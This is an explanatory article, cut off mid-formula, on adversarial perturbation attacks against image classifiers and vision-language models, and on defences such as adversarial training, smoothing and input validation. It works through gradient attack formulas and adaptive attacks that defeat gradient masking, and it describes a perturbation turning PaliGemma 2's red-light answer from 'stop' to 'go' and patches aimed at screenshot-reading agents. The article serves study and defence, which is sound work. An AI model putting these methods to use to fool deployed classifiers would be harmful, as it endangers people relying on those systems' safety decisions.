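# Adversarial perturbation attacks on classifiers: input validation, anomaly detection and model rollback as defences

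## How a small change to an input changes a classifier's answer

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It may label an email as spam or legitimate, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which calculate their answers using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these using labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small change, chosen to make a classifier get it wrong. In images, the change is often too small for a person to notice.

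Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the first adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet labelled the altered copies as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Later attacks have used plainly visible changes, such as printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier.

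### The classifier as a function

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. To change the answer, an attacker has to push x across the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

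A second function, the loss L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the classifier with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct class is y. The loss is large when the score of y is low compared with the scores of the other classes. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed examples, while an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. Both use the gradient, which is a list of slopes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 picture, one for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel value rises. Anyone who has the parameters can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses.

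The perturbation is the change δ = x′ − x, and its size depends on the distance used to measure it. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make under the stated distance. A budget means little unless the distance is stated, because altering every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of 1.74. Both measures are substitutes for the condition that a human observer would still give the picture its original label, which nobody can write down exactly.

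*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the geometry with points on a plane. Each point sits at the centre of a small square that contains every allowed perturbation of it. A straight line can separate two groups of points perfectly and still cut through their squares, and the corners on the wrong side of the line are adversarial examples. A boundary that separates the whole squares has to curve much more, so a classifier can be right about every point in its test set while adversarial examples lie close to many of them.

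### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier with two classes shows where the effect comes from. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b to get one score, s = w·x + b. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Suppose there are 3,072 pixel values, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314.

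Changing one value by the whole budget moves the score by only about 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then lower the score, by a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. A cat picture with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.46, and the answer changes to "dog".

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by the same 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and because the variances of independent contributions add, its typical size (its standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. The worst direction is therefore about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size. This factor is √3,072 because the sum of n contributions grows in proportion to n when they line up, but its typical size grows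 only as √n when their signs are random. The factor is greater for larger pictures, reaching about 388 at 224 by 224 pixels, where there are 150,528 values.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalised the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst perturbation within an L∞ limit of ε moves the score by ε·m·n. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% with a limit of 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable.

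Experiments on neural networks show a similar gap, in that a network can tolerate large random changes to an input but fail on much smaller chosen ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a small network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations computed for that kind of network reduced accuracy to zero with roughly one sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation. Training a network on noisy inputs does little to protect it from chosen changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel, it misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, against 89.4% for a comparable network trained without the noise.

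### Two ways to compute the perturbation

In a linear classifier the weights give the worst direction at once. In a neural network the slopes differ from place to place, and the attacker uses the gradient at the input instead. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each slope by +1 or −1. Take three pixel values from the cat picture, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, with weights +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. The loss for "cat" rises as the score falls, so the slopes have the opposite signs to the weights, which makes them negative, positive and negative. Multiplying each sign by the budget of 0.031 and adding the result to the pixel value gives 0.469, 0.231 and 0.869. The other 3,069 values change in the same way. The method uses only the sign of each slope, not its steepness, because an L∞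 budget lets every value change by the full 0.031 regardless of how much the others change. The result is exactly the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, but an approximation for a neural network, because the method assumes that the slopes at x stay the same over the whole step.

The approximation is often good enough for an attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.1 on preprocessed images, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a network's error rate to 87.15%. The network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so high confidence does not show that an input is clean.

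Projected gradient descent replaces the single step by several short ones and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. (The method is called descent, although the attacker raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of 2, on the 0–255 scale, from a random starting point within the budget. A pixel value that was originally 120 may then lie anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 127 and its slope is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. A value that was originally 60 may lie anywhere from 52 to 68. If it starts at 55 and its slope is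 negative, the step takes it to 53, and the projection leaves it there. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, more than the budget, so a value that first moves in the wrong direction can still reverse.

How much an attacker gains by repeating the step depends on how nonlinear the network is. Mądry and colleagues tested a network they had trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. It classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent with the same limit on perturbation size. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses for each image were similar, so one run usually finds a perturbation about as damaging as any the method can find. Researchers have since built stronger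 attacks for testing defences.

The method also works on newer systems that produce text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies it to PaliGemma 2, an openly available model that takes a picture and a question as input. The model was shown a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The attack lowered the score of "stop" minus the score of "go". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty, by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure also produced "eject" when that was the target, an answer that a designer expecting only "stop" or "go" might never have considered.

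### Why such directions exist

The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces networks with such sensitive directions or why different networks share them.

Adversarial examples made on one model tend to fool other models trained for the same task, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues found it in their first experiments. They looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. They then split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made on a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1,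 the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength caused errors only 2.7% of the time.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space. The pockets would be so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains an example from one, but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image. This would explain how a classifier can have high test accuracy and still be vulnerable on almost every image. It does not explain transferability, since there is no obvious reason why two networks should have pockets in the same places. Szegedy and colleagues also said they did not know how often the pockets occur.

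Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples occupy broad, continuous regions rather than small pockets. When they moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled long, unbroken stretches. If the direction matters more than the exact point, and if networks trained on the same task learn roughly the same weights, then adversarial examples made for one network should also fool others. As a check, they compared the mistakes of a deep network with those of a plain linear classifier. Where both got an adversarial example wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A third kind of model, which responds only near particular points, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Linear behaviour thus explains a large share of the shared mistakes, though Goodfellow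 and colleagues did not claim that it explains all of them.

Later measurements showed that the networks tested are not exactly linear over the distance an attack covers. Many neural networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial counterpart crosses many such regions, and that gradient-sign directions tend to cross more of them than random directions do. The slopes in neighbouring regions may still be similar, however, so the networks could be approximately linear, which would be enough for a one-step attack to succeed.

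Another explanation concerns the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that the expected value of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this agreement survives the worst perturbation within the budget. Photographs may contain real patterns that are useful but not robust: they are too faint for people to see, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a classifier from using them.

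In one experiment, researchers randomly picked another class for every CIFAR-10 training image, added a small perturbation that made a standard network answer with that class, and labelled the image with it. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. The researchers trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. A little visible information might leak into the labels in that version. In a second version, a fixed rule turned each true class into a particular wrong one, so that everything visible in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore carry information about the classes that also holds for natural photographs.

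If this account is right, adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks because those networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. The better a design learned from the mislabelled dataset, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled standard networks of that design.

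They also said that adversarial examples could have other causes, and there is now good evidence of one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment with similar success. They then trained four more copies of a network from different random starting parameters and measured whether a perturbation made for the first also changed the output of the copies. Small budgets often produced what they call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one trained network that the copies did not share. Above a certain budget, most perturbations exploited shared features. Under the mild random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label in about 86% of cases. The division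 is probably a matter of degree, as Crawford and colleagues concede, but it suggests that a defender should expect some adversarial examples to work on only one model and others to work on most models for the task.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should count as useful features at all. The most recent proposals focus on how networks represent concepts internally. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap, which is known as superposition. Changing the representation of one concept then disturbs others, and an attacker can combine many such disturbances. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the best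 perturbation from the overlaps. Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbation. Transfer of attacks between such networks rose from 5% to 98% as their internal arrangements became more alike. They found the predicted patterns in image classifiers too, mainly ones with a deliberately narrow layer near the output, and regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for the weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest it may be the primary cause. However, their evidence that changing superposition changes robustness comes from toy models, and they note that researchers still have no consensus on the mechanism.

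These accounts are more compatible than their titles imply. Near-linear behaviour explains how tiny changes add up, fragile features explain what ordinary training gains by using sensitive directions, and superposition describes how a network might store those features. None gives a defender reason to expect the weakness to disappear as ordinary accuracy improves.

### What the attacker knows and what the attack leaves behind

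Both gradient methods need the model's parameters, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, or nothing at all. Vassilev and colleagues give somewhat wider formal definitions, in which white-box attackers also know the training data and a range of "gray-box" attackers have partial knowledge, such as the design of a network but not its parameters.

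An attack is harder without access to the model's parameters, but still possible. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate how they change with the input by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the results. If it returns only labels, the attacker can use repeated queries to trace the decision boundary, and recent methods of this kind typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can't query the model may still train a substitute for the same task, use white-box methods to compute adversarial examples on it, and rely on transferability, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool another.

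All of these are evasion attacks, which alter inputs at the time of use, whereas poisoning attacks alter the training data and so change the model itself. A backdoor attack does both. The attacker first plants a hidden pattern through the training data, then adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. Backdoor attacks count as poisoning here because the pattern works only on a model the attacker has already changed.

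An evasion attack leaves the model's parameters and decision boundary unchanged. Rollback, which replaces the current model with an earlier saved version, can remove the effects of poisoning if the saved version predates the poisoned data. After an evasion attack, however, a backup of the same version will give the same wrong answer to the same perturbed image. A version with different parameters may answer correctly, but only if the adversarial example does not transfer to it. How often adversarial examples transfer has to be measured for the versions in question.

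## Stating the threat and measuring how exposed a classifier is

Whether a classifier withstands an attack depends on what the attacker can do. Measuring its exposure therefore starts with a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. The attacker's knowledge can range from nothing to the classifier's parameters, training data and defences. Access covers what the attacker can alter and observe, such as every pixel of an image file, the part of a scene under a sticker, or the answers to submitted queries. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Evasion needs only control over inputs or query access. The other four concern the training data, its labels, the model and the source code, and are mostly used for poisoning.

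Much of the research on images uses a threat model in which the attacker knows the parameters and the defence, may change every pixel value by at most 8/255, and succeeds with any wrong answer. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the pixel limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes an ordinary network for comparison. That network classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack and 0.00% under this threat model.

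The linear cat-and-dog classifier, with weights of ±0.01, shows how much the wording matters. The cat picture has a score of 0.5, so the classifier's answer changes if the score falls by more than 0.5.

| What the attacker may do | How far the score can fall | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change each value by 8/255, up or down at random | typically 0.02 | cat |
| Move the picture by an L2 distance of 0.5 | 0.28 | cat |
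| Change each value by up to 4/255 | 0.48 | cat |
| Change each value by up to 8/255 | 0.96 | dog |
| Repaint a mid-grey patch of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.96 | dog |

The patch contains 192 values, and each can move by 0.5, to black or to full brightness, so the total is 192 × 0.01 × 0.5. This attacker leaves fifteen sixteenths of the picture untouched but can change values inside the patch by about 16 times the 8/255 limit, so a test at that limit doesn't measure how exposed the classifier is to stickers.

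Real networks are just as sensitive to the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a small adversarially trained design: 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. These figures probably come from a separate network for each budget, and a single network trained for 8/255 would probably do even worse at the larger ones. The choice of distance matters too. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten networks from the L∞ leaderboard under L∞, L2 and L1 (the sum of all the changes), and reports worst-case failures that testing under one distance had missed.

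### The smallest change that works

The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent fix a budget and raise the loss as far as they can within it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turned the problem round in 2017. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to Zₜ(x + δ) > Zᵢ(x + δ) for every other class i

Here Zᵢ is the network's score for class i, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The condition on the scores is hard to handle directly because a network is so nonlinear. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

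minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The function f measures how far the target class trails the strongest other class. Its minimum is −κ, where κ is a margin the attacker chooses, so the attack gains nothing by increasing the target class's lead beyond κ. The constant c weights failure against the size of the change. The attacker can minimise the whole expression with ordinary gradient descent, repeating the process with different values of c to find the smallest that works.

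For the cat picture, with κ = 0, c = 1 is too low because the best trade-off leaves the score at 0.35 and the classifier still outputs "cat". Once c exceeds about 3.3, the score reaches zero, the decision boundary, at an L2 distance of 0.90. Raising c further changes nothing, but a very small positive κ is enough to move the picture across the boundary.

The attack measures a distance for each image instead of recording a pass or a fail. A defender can find the robust accuracy for any budget by counting the images whose distance exceeds it. In a neural network, the descent can miss the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the true distance may be shorter. The attack has versions for L2, L∞ and L0 (the number of values changed). According to Vassilev and colleagues, it was effective against defensive distillation, an early defence that trained one network on the softened outputs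 of another.

### AutoAttack

Attacks with settings to tune make it hard to compare defences, because a careless choice of settings can make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed battery of four attacks that need no tuning for each model. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, give the results of each part for one defended CIFAR-10 network at 8/255:

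| Attack | Method | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes, on the usual training loss | 70.36% |
| APGD-DLR | the same, on a loss built from differences between class scores | 67.78% |
| FAB | search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer | 68.26% |
| Square Attack | random changes, kept if the returned scores show that they help | 74.05% |
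| All four | | 67.73% |

Square Attack needs only black-box access and used an average of 3,873 queries per image. For the same network and budget, a defender might therefore report 74% if they assumed attackers would never obtain the parameters, but under 68% if they assumed attackers would.

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. Pan and colleagues built an attack that lets the perturbation temporarily exceed the budget during the search, then brings it back within the budget. It reduced the network's score to 67.55% by finding 18 additional vulnerable images. They ran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 random seeds, and it never succeeded on ten of the images. Their attack gave a lower score than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 defended models, but usually by well under one percentage point, which suggests that AutoAttack's scores for models of this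 kind are close to right. AutoAttack took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single graphics processor for the two top CIFAR-10 models, while the new attack needed about a thirty-eighth as many forward passes.

### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and it can completely defeat a defence that withstands the fixed set.

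Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the cat-and-dog classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then multiplies the budget by the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original picture. A test with that method would show robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs the classifier gets right.

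An attacker who knows about the rounding computes the gradient as if it were absent and shifts each value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score. If the values are spread evenly, about 31% of them cross a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by 0.1. The score falls by 3,072 × 0.31 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.96, the same as without the defence, because the rounding blocked one way of finding adversarial examples but did not remove any of them.

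Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The general form of the remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues report that it defeated several published defences, and that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 more with attacks designed for each. Detectors have also failed against attackers who knew of them. Some defences fail even against attacks that weren't designed for them. The 2020 edition of RobustBench lists four published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%.

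RobustBench relies mainly on AutoAttack because adaptive tests take a lot of time and nobody can standardise them. To justify this, it accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, give deterministic outputs, and don't run an optimisation procedure on each input. Many cleaning steps and detectors break one of these rules, so their developers have to supply adaptive tests. One easy check is whether white-box attacks do worse than black-box ones. If they do, the gradients are probably misleading, because an attacker with the parameters can do everything a black-box attacker can.

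Adaptive attacks have so far depended on expertise that few people have. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of March 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so it would be unwise to trust a defence merely because nobody has published an attack on it.

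### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which the adversarial examples carry their correct labels, is among the defences that have held up. Mathematically it is a problem with two opposing parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed input x′ with the greatest loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. In practice, the training program runs several steps of projected gradient descent on each image in a batch, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight times as many passes through the network as in ordinary training.

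For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly, and the worst-case score of a cat picture is w·x + b − ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Each weight lowers this score by ε times its absolute value, so a useful but fragile pattern can lower the score more than it raises it. This is one reason adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy on clean images.

The protection is specific to the budget and distance used in training. Robustness on new images also sometimes gets worse as training continues. Pan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a shortage of data, and note that additional real or computer-generated images have raised robust accuracy considerably.

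### Certificates from random noise

An adversarially trained network has a measured score, which a new attack may lower. Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead. The defender takes an image, makes many copies with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning class has probability p > ½ under this noise, no perturbation with an L2 length below

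R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and the proportion of votes for each class can't change much.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.62. If p were 0.8, R would be 0.21. Doubling σ would double R for the same p, but the network would have to classify much noisier pictures, so both p and accuracy would tend to fall.

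Such a certificate holds against every attack, including adaptive attacks and ones not yet invented. It guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong, and only some images in a test set receive a certificate. The standard form also covers only changes within a given L2 length. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.62. For a 224 by 224 picture, even 4/255 gives a length of 6.1. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, smoothing and formal verification the most promising directions. Formal verification, which analyses a network's possible outputs mathematically, requires a great deal of computing.

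### Current scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the best figures about RobustBench, comparing all 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand.

| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
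| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal features. The top robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by about nine points since late 2020, when it was 65.87%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The average robust accuracy is much lower than the best, with 53.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 46.69% on ImageNet.

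Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the best defended model misclassifies 64 without an attack, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make it misclassify at least 183 more. Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap in clean accuracy was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

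Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If the best ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, as the ordinary network on RobustBench did, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are adversarial on CIFAR-10, or about 16% on ImageNet. If a mistake under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops to about one input in 1,300. Few operators will see attacks on 7% of their inputs, which helps to explain the appeal of defences that leave the classifier unchanged and check its inputs.

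### Recent demonstrations

RisingAttacK is a small-perturbation attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) starts from the same smallest-change problem as Carlini and Wagner but keeps the condition on the scores as a constraint. At each step, the attack approximates the network by a linear function around the current image and solves for the smallest change that puts the chosen classes on top. It was tested with white-box access to four widely used ImageNet networks, on 1,000 images that all four classified correctly. With one target class and 60 steps, it succeeded on 94% to 100% of attempts, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged between 1.3 and 2.2 of the 256 brightness levels. It could also set the network's top 20 classes in order, with success rates of 83% to 99.6%, though that took changes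 of 7 to 12 levels. These results cover only four standard networks with ordinary pretrained parameters. North Carolina State University's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, makes the broader claim that the method is effective against all of the most widely used vision systems.

NVIDIA also used a slight perturbation of the whole image to change PaliGemma 2's answer at a red light from "stop" to "go". NVIDIA assumed white-box access and a fixed question known in advance, but gave no figure for ε, so readers cannot compare the result with a robust accuracy. A second version confined the changes to a visible square, imitating a sticker, and needed almost pixel-perfect placement. An attacker can make such patches more reliable by optimising them over many random shifts, rotations and brightness levels, a technique called Expectation Over Transformation. Placement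 is easier on a computer screen, where an advertisement in a web page could show the patch to an AI agent that works from screenshots.

Other models that take images and text vary widely in how easily attacks fool them. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks generally succeeded more often as the budget grew. The success rate was at least 26% on FastVLM but stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust, or this attack may just suit it poorly. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) computed perturbations on openly available image encoders and transferred them to other models, including closed commercial ones such as GPT-5.4. Direct transfer worked less well on the closed models than on open ones, though the paper's own method improved on earlier methods.

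The stereo-vision attack differs in that the change is visible and the target isn't a classifier. A stereo system estimates distance by finding the same point in the pictures from two cameras and measuring how far it has shifted between them. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a pattern that repeats every s pixels makes shifts of d, d + s and d + 2s match equally well. Distance is inversely proportional to the shift, so if an object 7 metres away has a true shift of 20 pixels and the system settles on 25, the estimate becomes 5.6 metres. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers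 found the weakness across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker. Simple repetition isn't always enough to cause a large error. In one test in *DepthVanish*, the system estimated that a patch with a plainly repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away when the true distance was 7.

Visible patterns can also mislead drones. *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* (heise online) reports that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, printed a pattern on an umbrella that made a tracking drone treat the person holding it as moving away. The drone kept approaching until it was close enough to catch in a net.

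Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. A threat model for such a detector has to include these changes, even though they exceed any perturbation budget of a few brightness levels.

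## Checking and cleaning inputs before they are classified

Ordinary input validation can be the first step in a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged. Before passing an uploaded picture to the classifier, a program checks that the file decodes correctly in its stated format, that its size and dimensions are within limits, and that every pixel value is a number in the permitted range. It checks any accompanying data against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of data each may contain. It may also check provenance, for instance by verifying a digital signature that shows which camera sent the file and that nobody has altered it since.

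These checks stop corrupt files that would crash the program and huge images that would exhaust its memory. They also stop some crude attacks on the classifier. Suppose a service expects pixel values as decimal numbers from 0 to 1 but doesn't check the range. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier, an attacker could choose one value whose weight is −0.01 and set it to 60. The score of the cat picture would fall from 0.5 to about −0.1, and the answer would change to "dog". With a range check, one value can move the score by at most 0.01.

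A perturbed image passes every check on the file itself. Changing a pixel value from 120 to 128 doesn't affect the format or the dimensions, and 128 is as valid a value as 120. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 levels, each value can usually take 17 settings. The attacker can therefore easily choose from up to 17³⁰⁷² valid files for each picture. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) rounded all their adversarial images to 8-bit values so that each was a possible image file.

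A digital signature exposes changes to an image between the camera and the classifier. It doesn't help when the attacker is the legitimate sender, as with most uploads, or puts a sticker in front of the camera.

### Records and programs

Validation rules restrict an attacker more when the input is a record whose features depend on one another. For example, a classifier might detect malicious network traffic from the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the mean packet size. If a connection has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean of 500, an attack that treats the features as independent might change these to 10.4 packets, 4,800 bytes and a mean of 530. A validator can reject the result because packets come in whole numbers and 4,800 divided by 10.4 is about 462, not 530.

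An attacker who knows the rules can obey them, for example by padding the same 10 packets to a total of 6,000 bytes, which gives a mean of 600. The record is now consistent because it describes traffic that the attacker really sent. To find such changes, the attacker follows the slope of the loss along valid records only. One extra byte in a ten-packet connection raises the mean by 0.1, so the slope that matters is

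∂L/∂(bytes) + 0.1 · ∂L/∂(mean)

If the two terms have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the attacker has to send more padding or change another feature. The rule makes the attack harder but not impossible. A defender can also calculate the mean from the raw traffic instead of accepting it from the sender, which prevents inconsistent records.

Malware has to keep working, and most arbitrary changes to its bytes would stop it from running, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient. But Xu and colleagues point out that the attacker may need only one version that stays malicious and gets past the detector. Program files also contain parts that don't affect what the program does. At a 2018 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), the computer scientist Anish Athalye explained that attackers can evade a detector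 by altering a program's metadata. The change doesn't have to be small, since nobody compares the two versions by eye. A defender can leave metadata out of the features, but then loses whatever it revealed about ordinary malware.

### Rounding, smoothing and compression

Images have few rules of this kind, so researchers have tried to clean them instead, hoping to remove the perturbation and keep the content. The simplest method is bit-depth reduction, which keeps fewer brightness levels. To reduce a value x on the 0–1 scale to b bits, Xu and colleagues compute

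round((2ᵇ − 1) · x) / (2ᵇ − 1)

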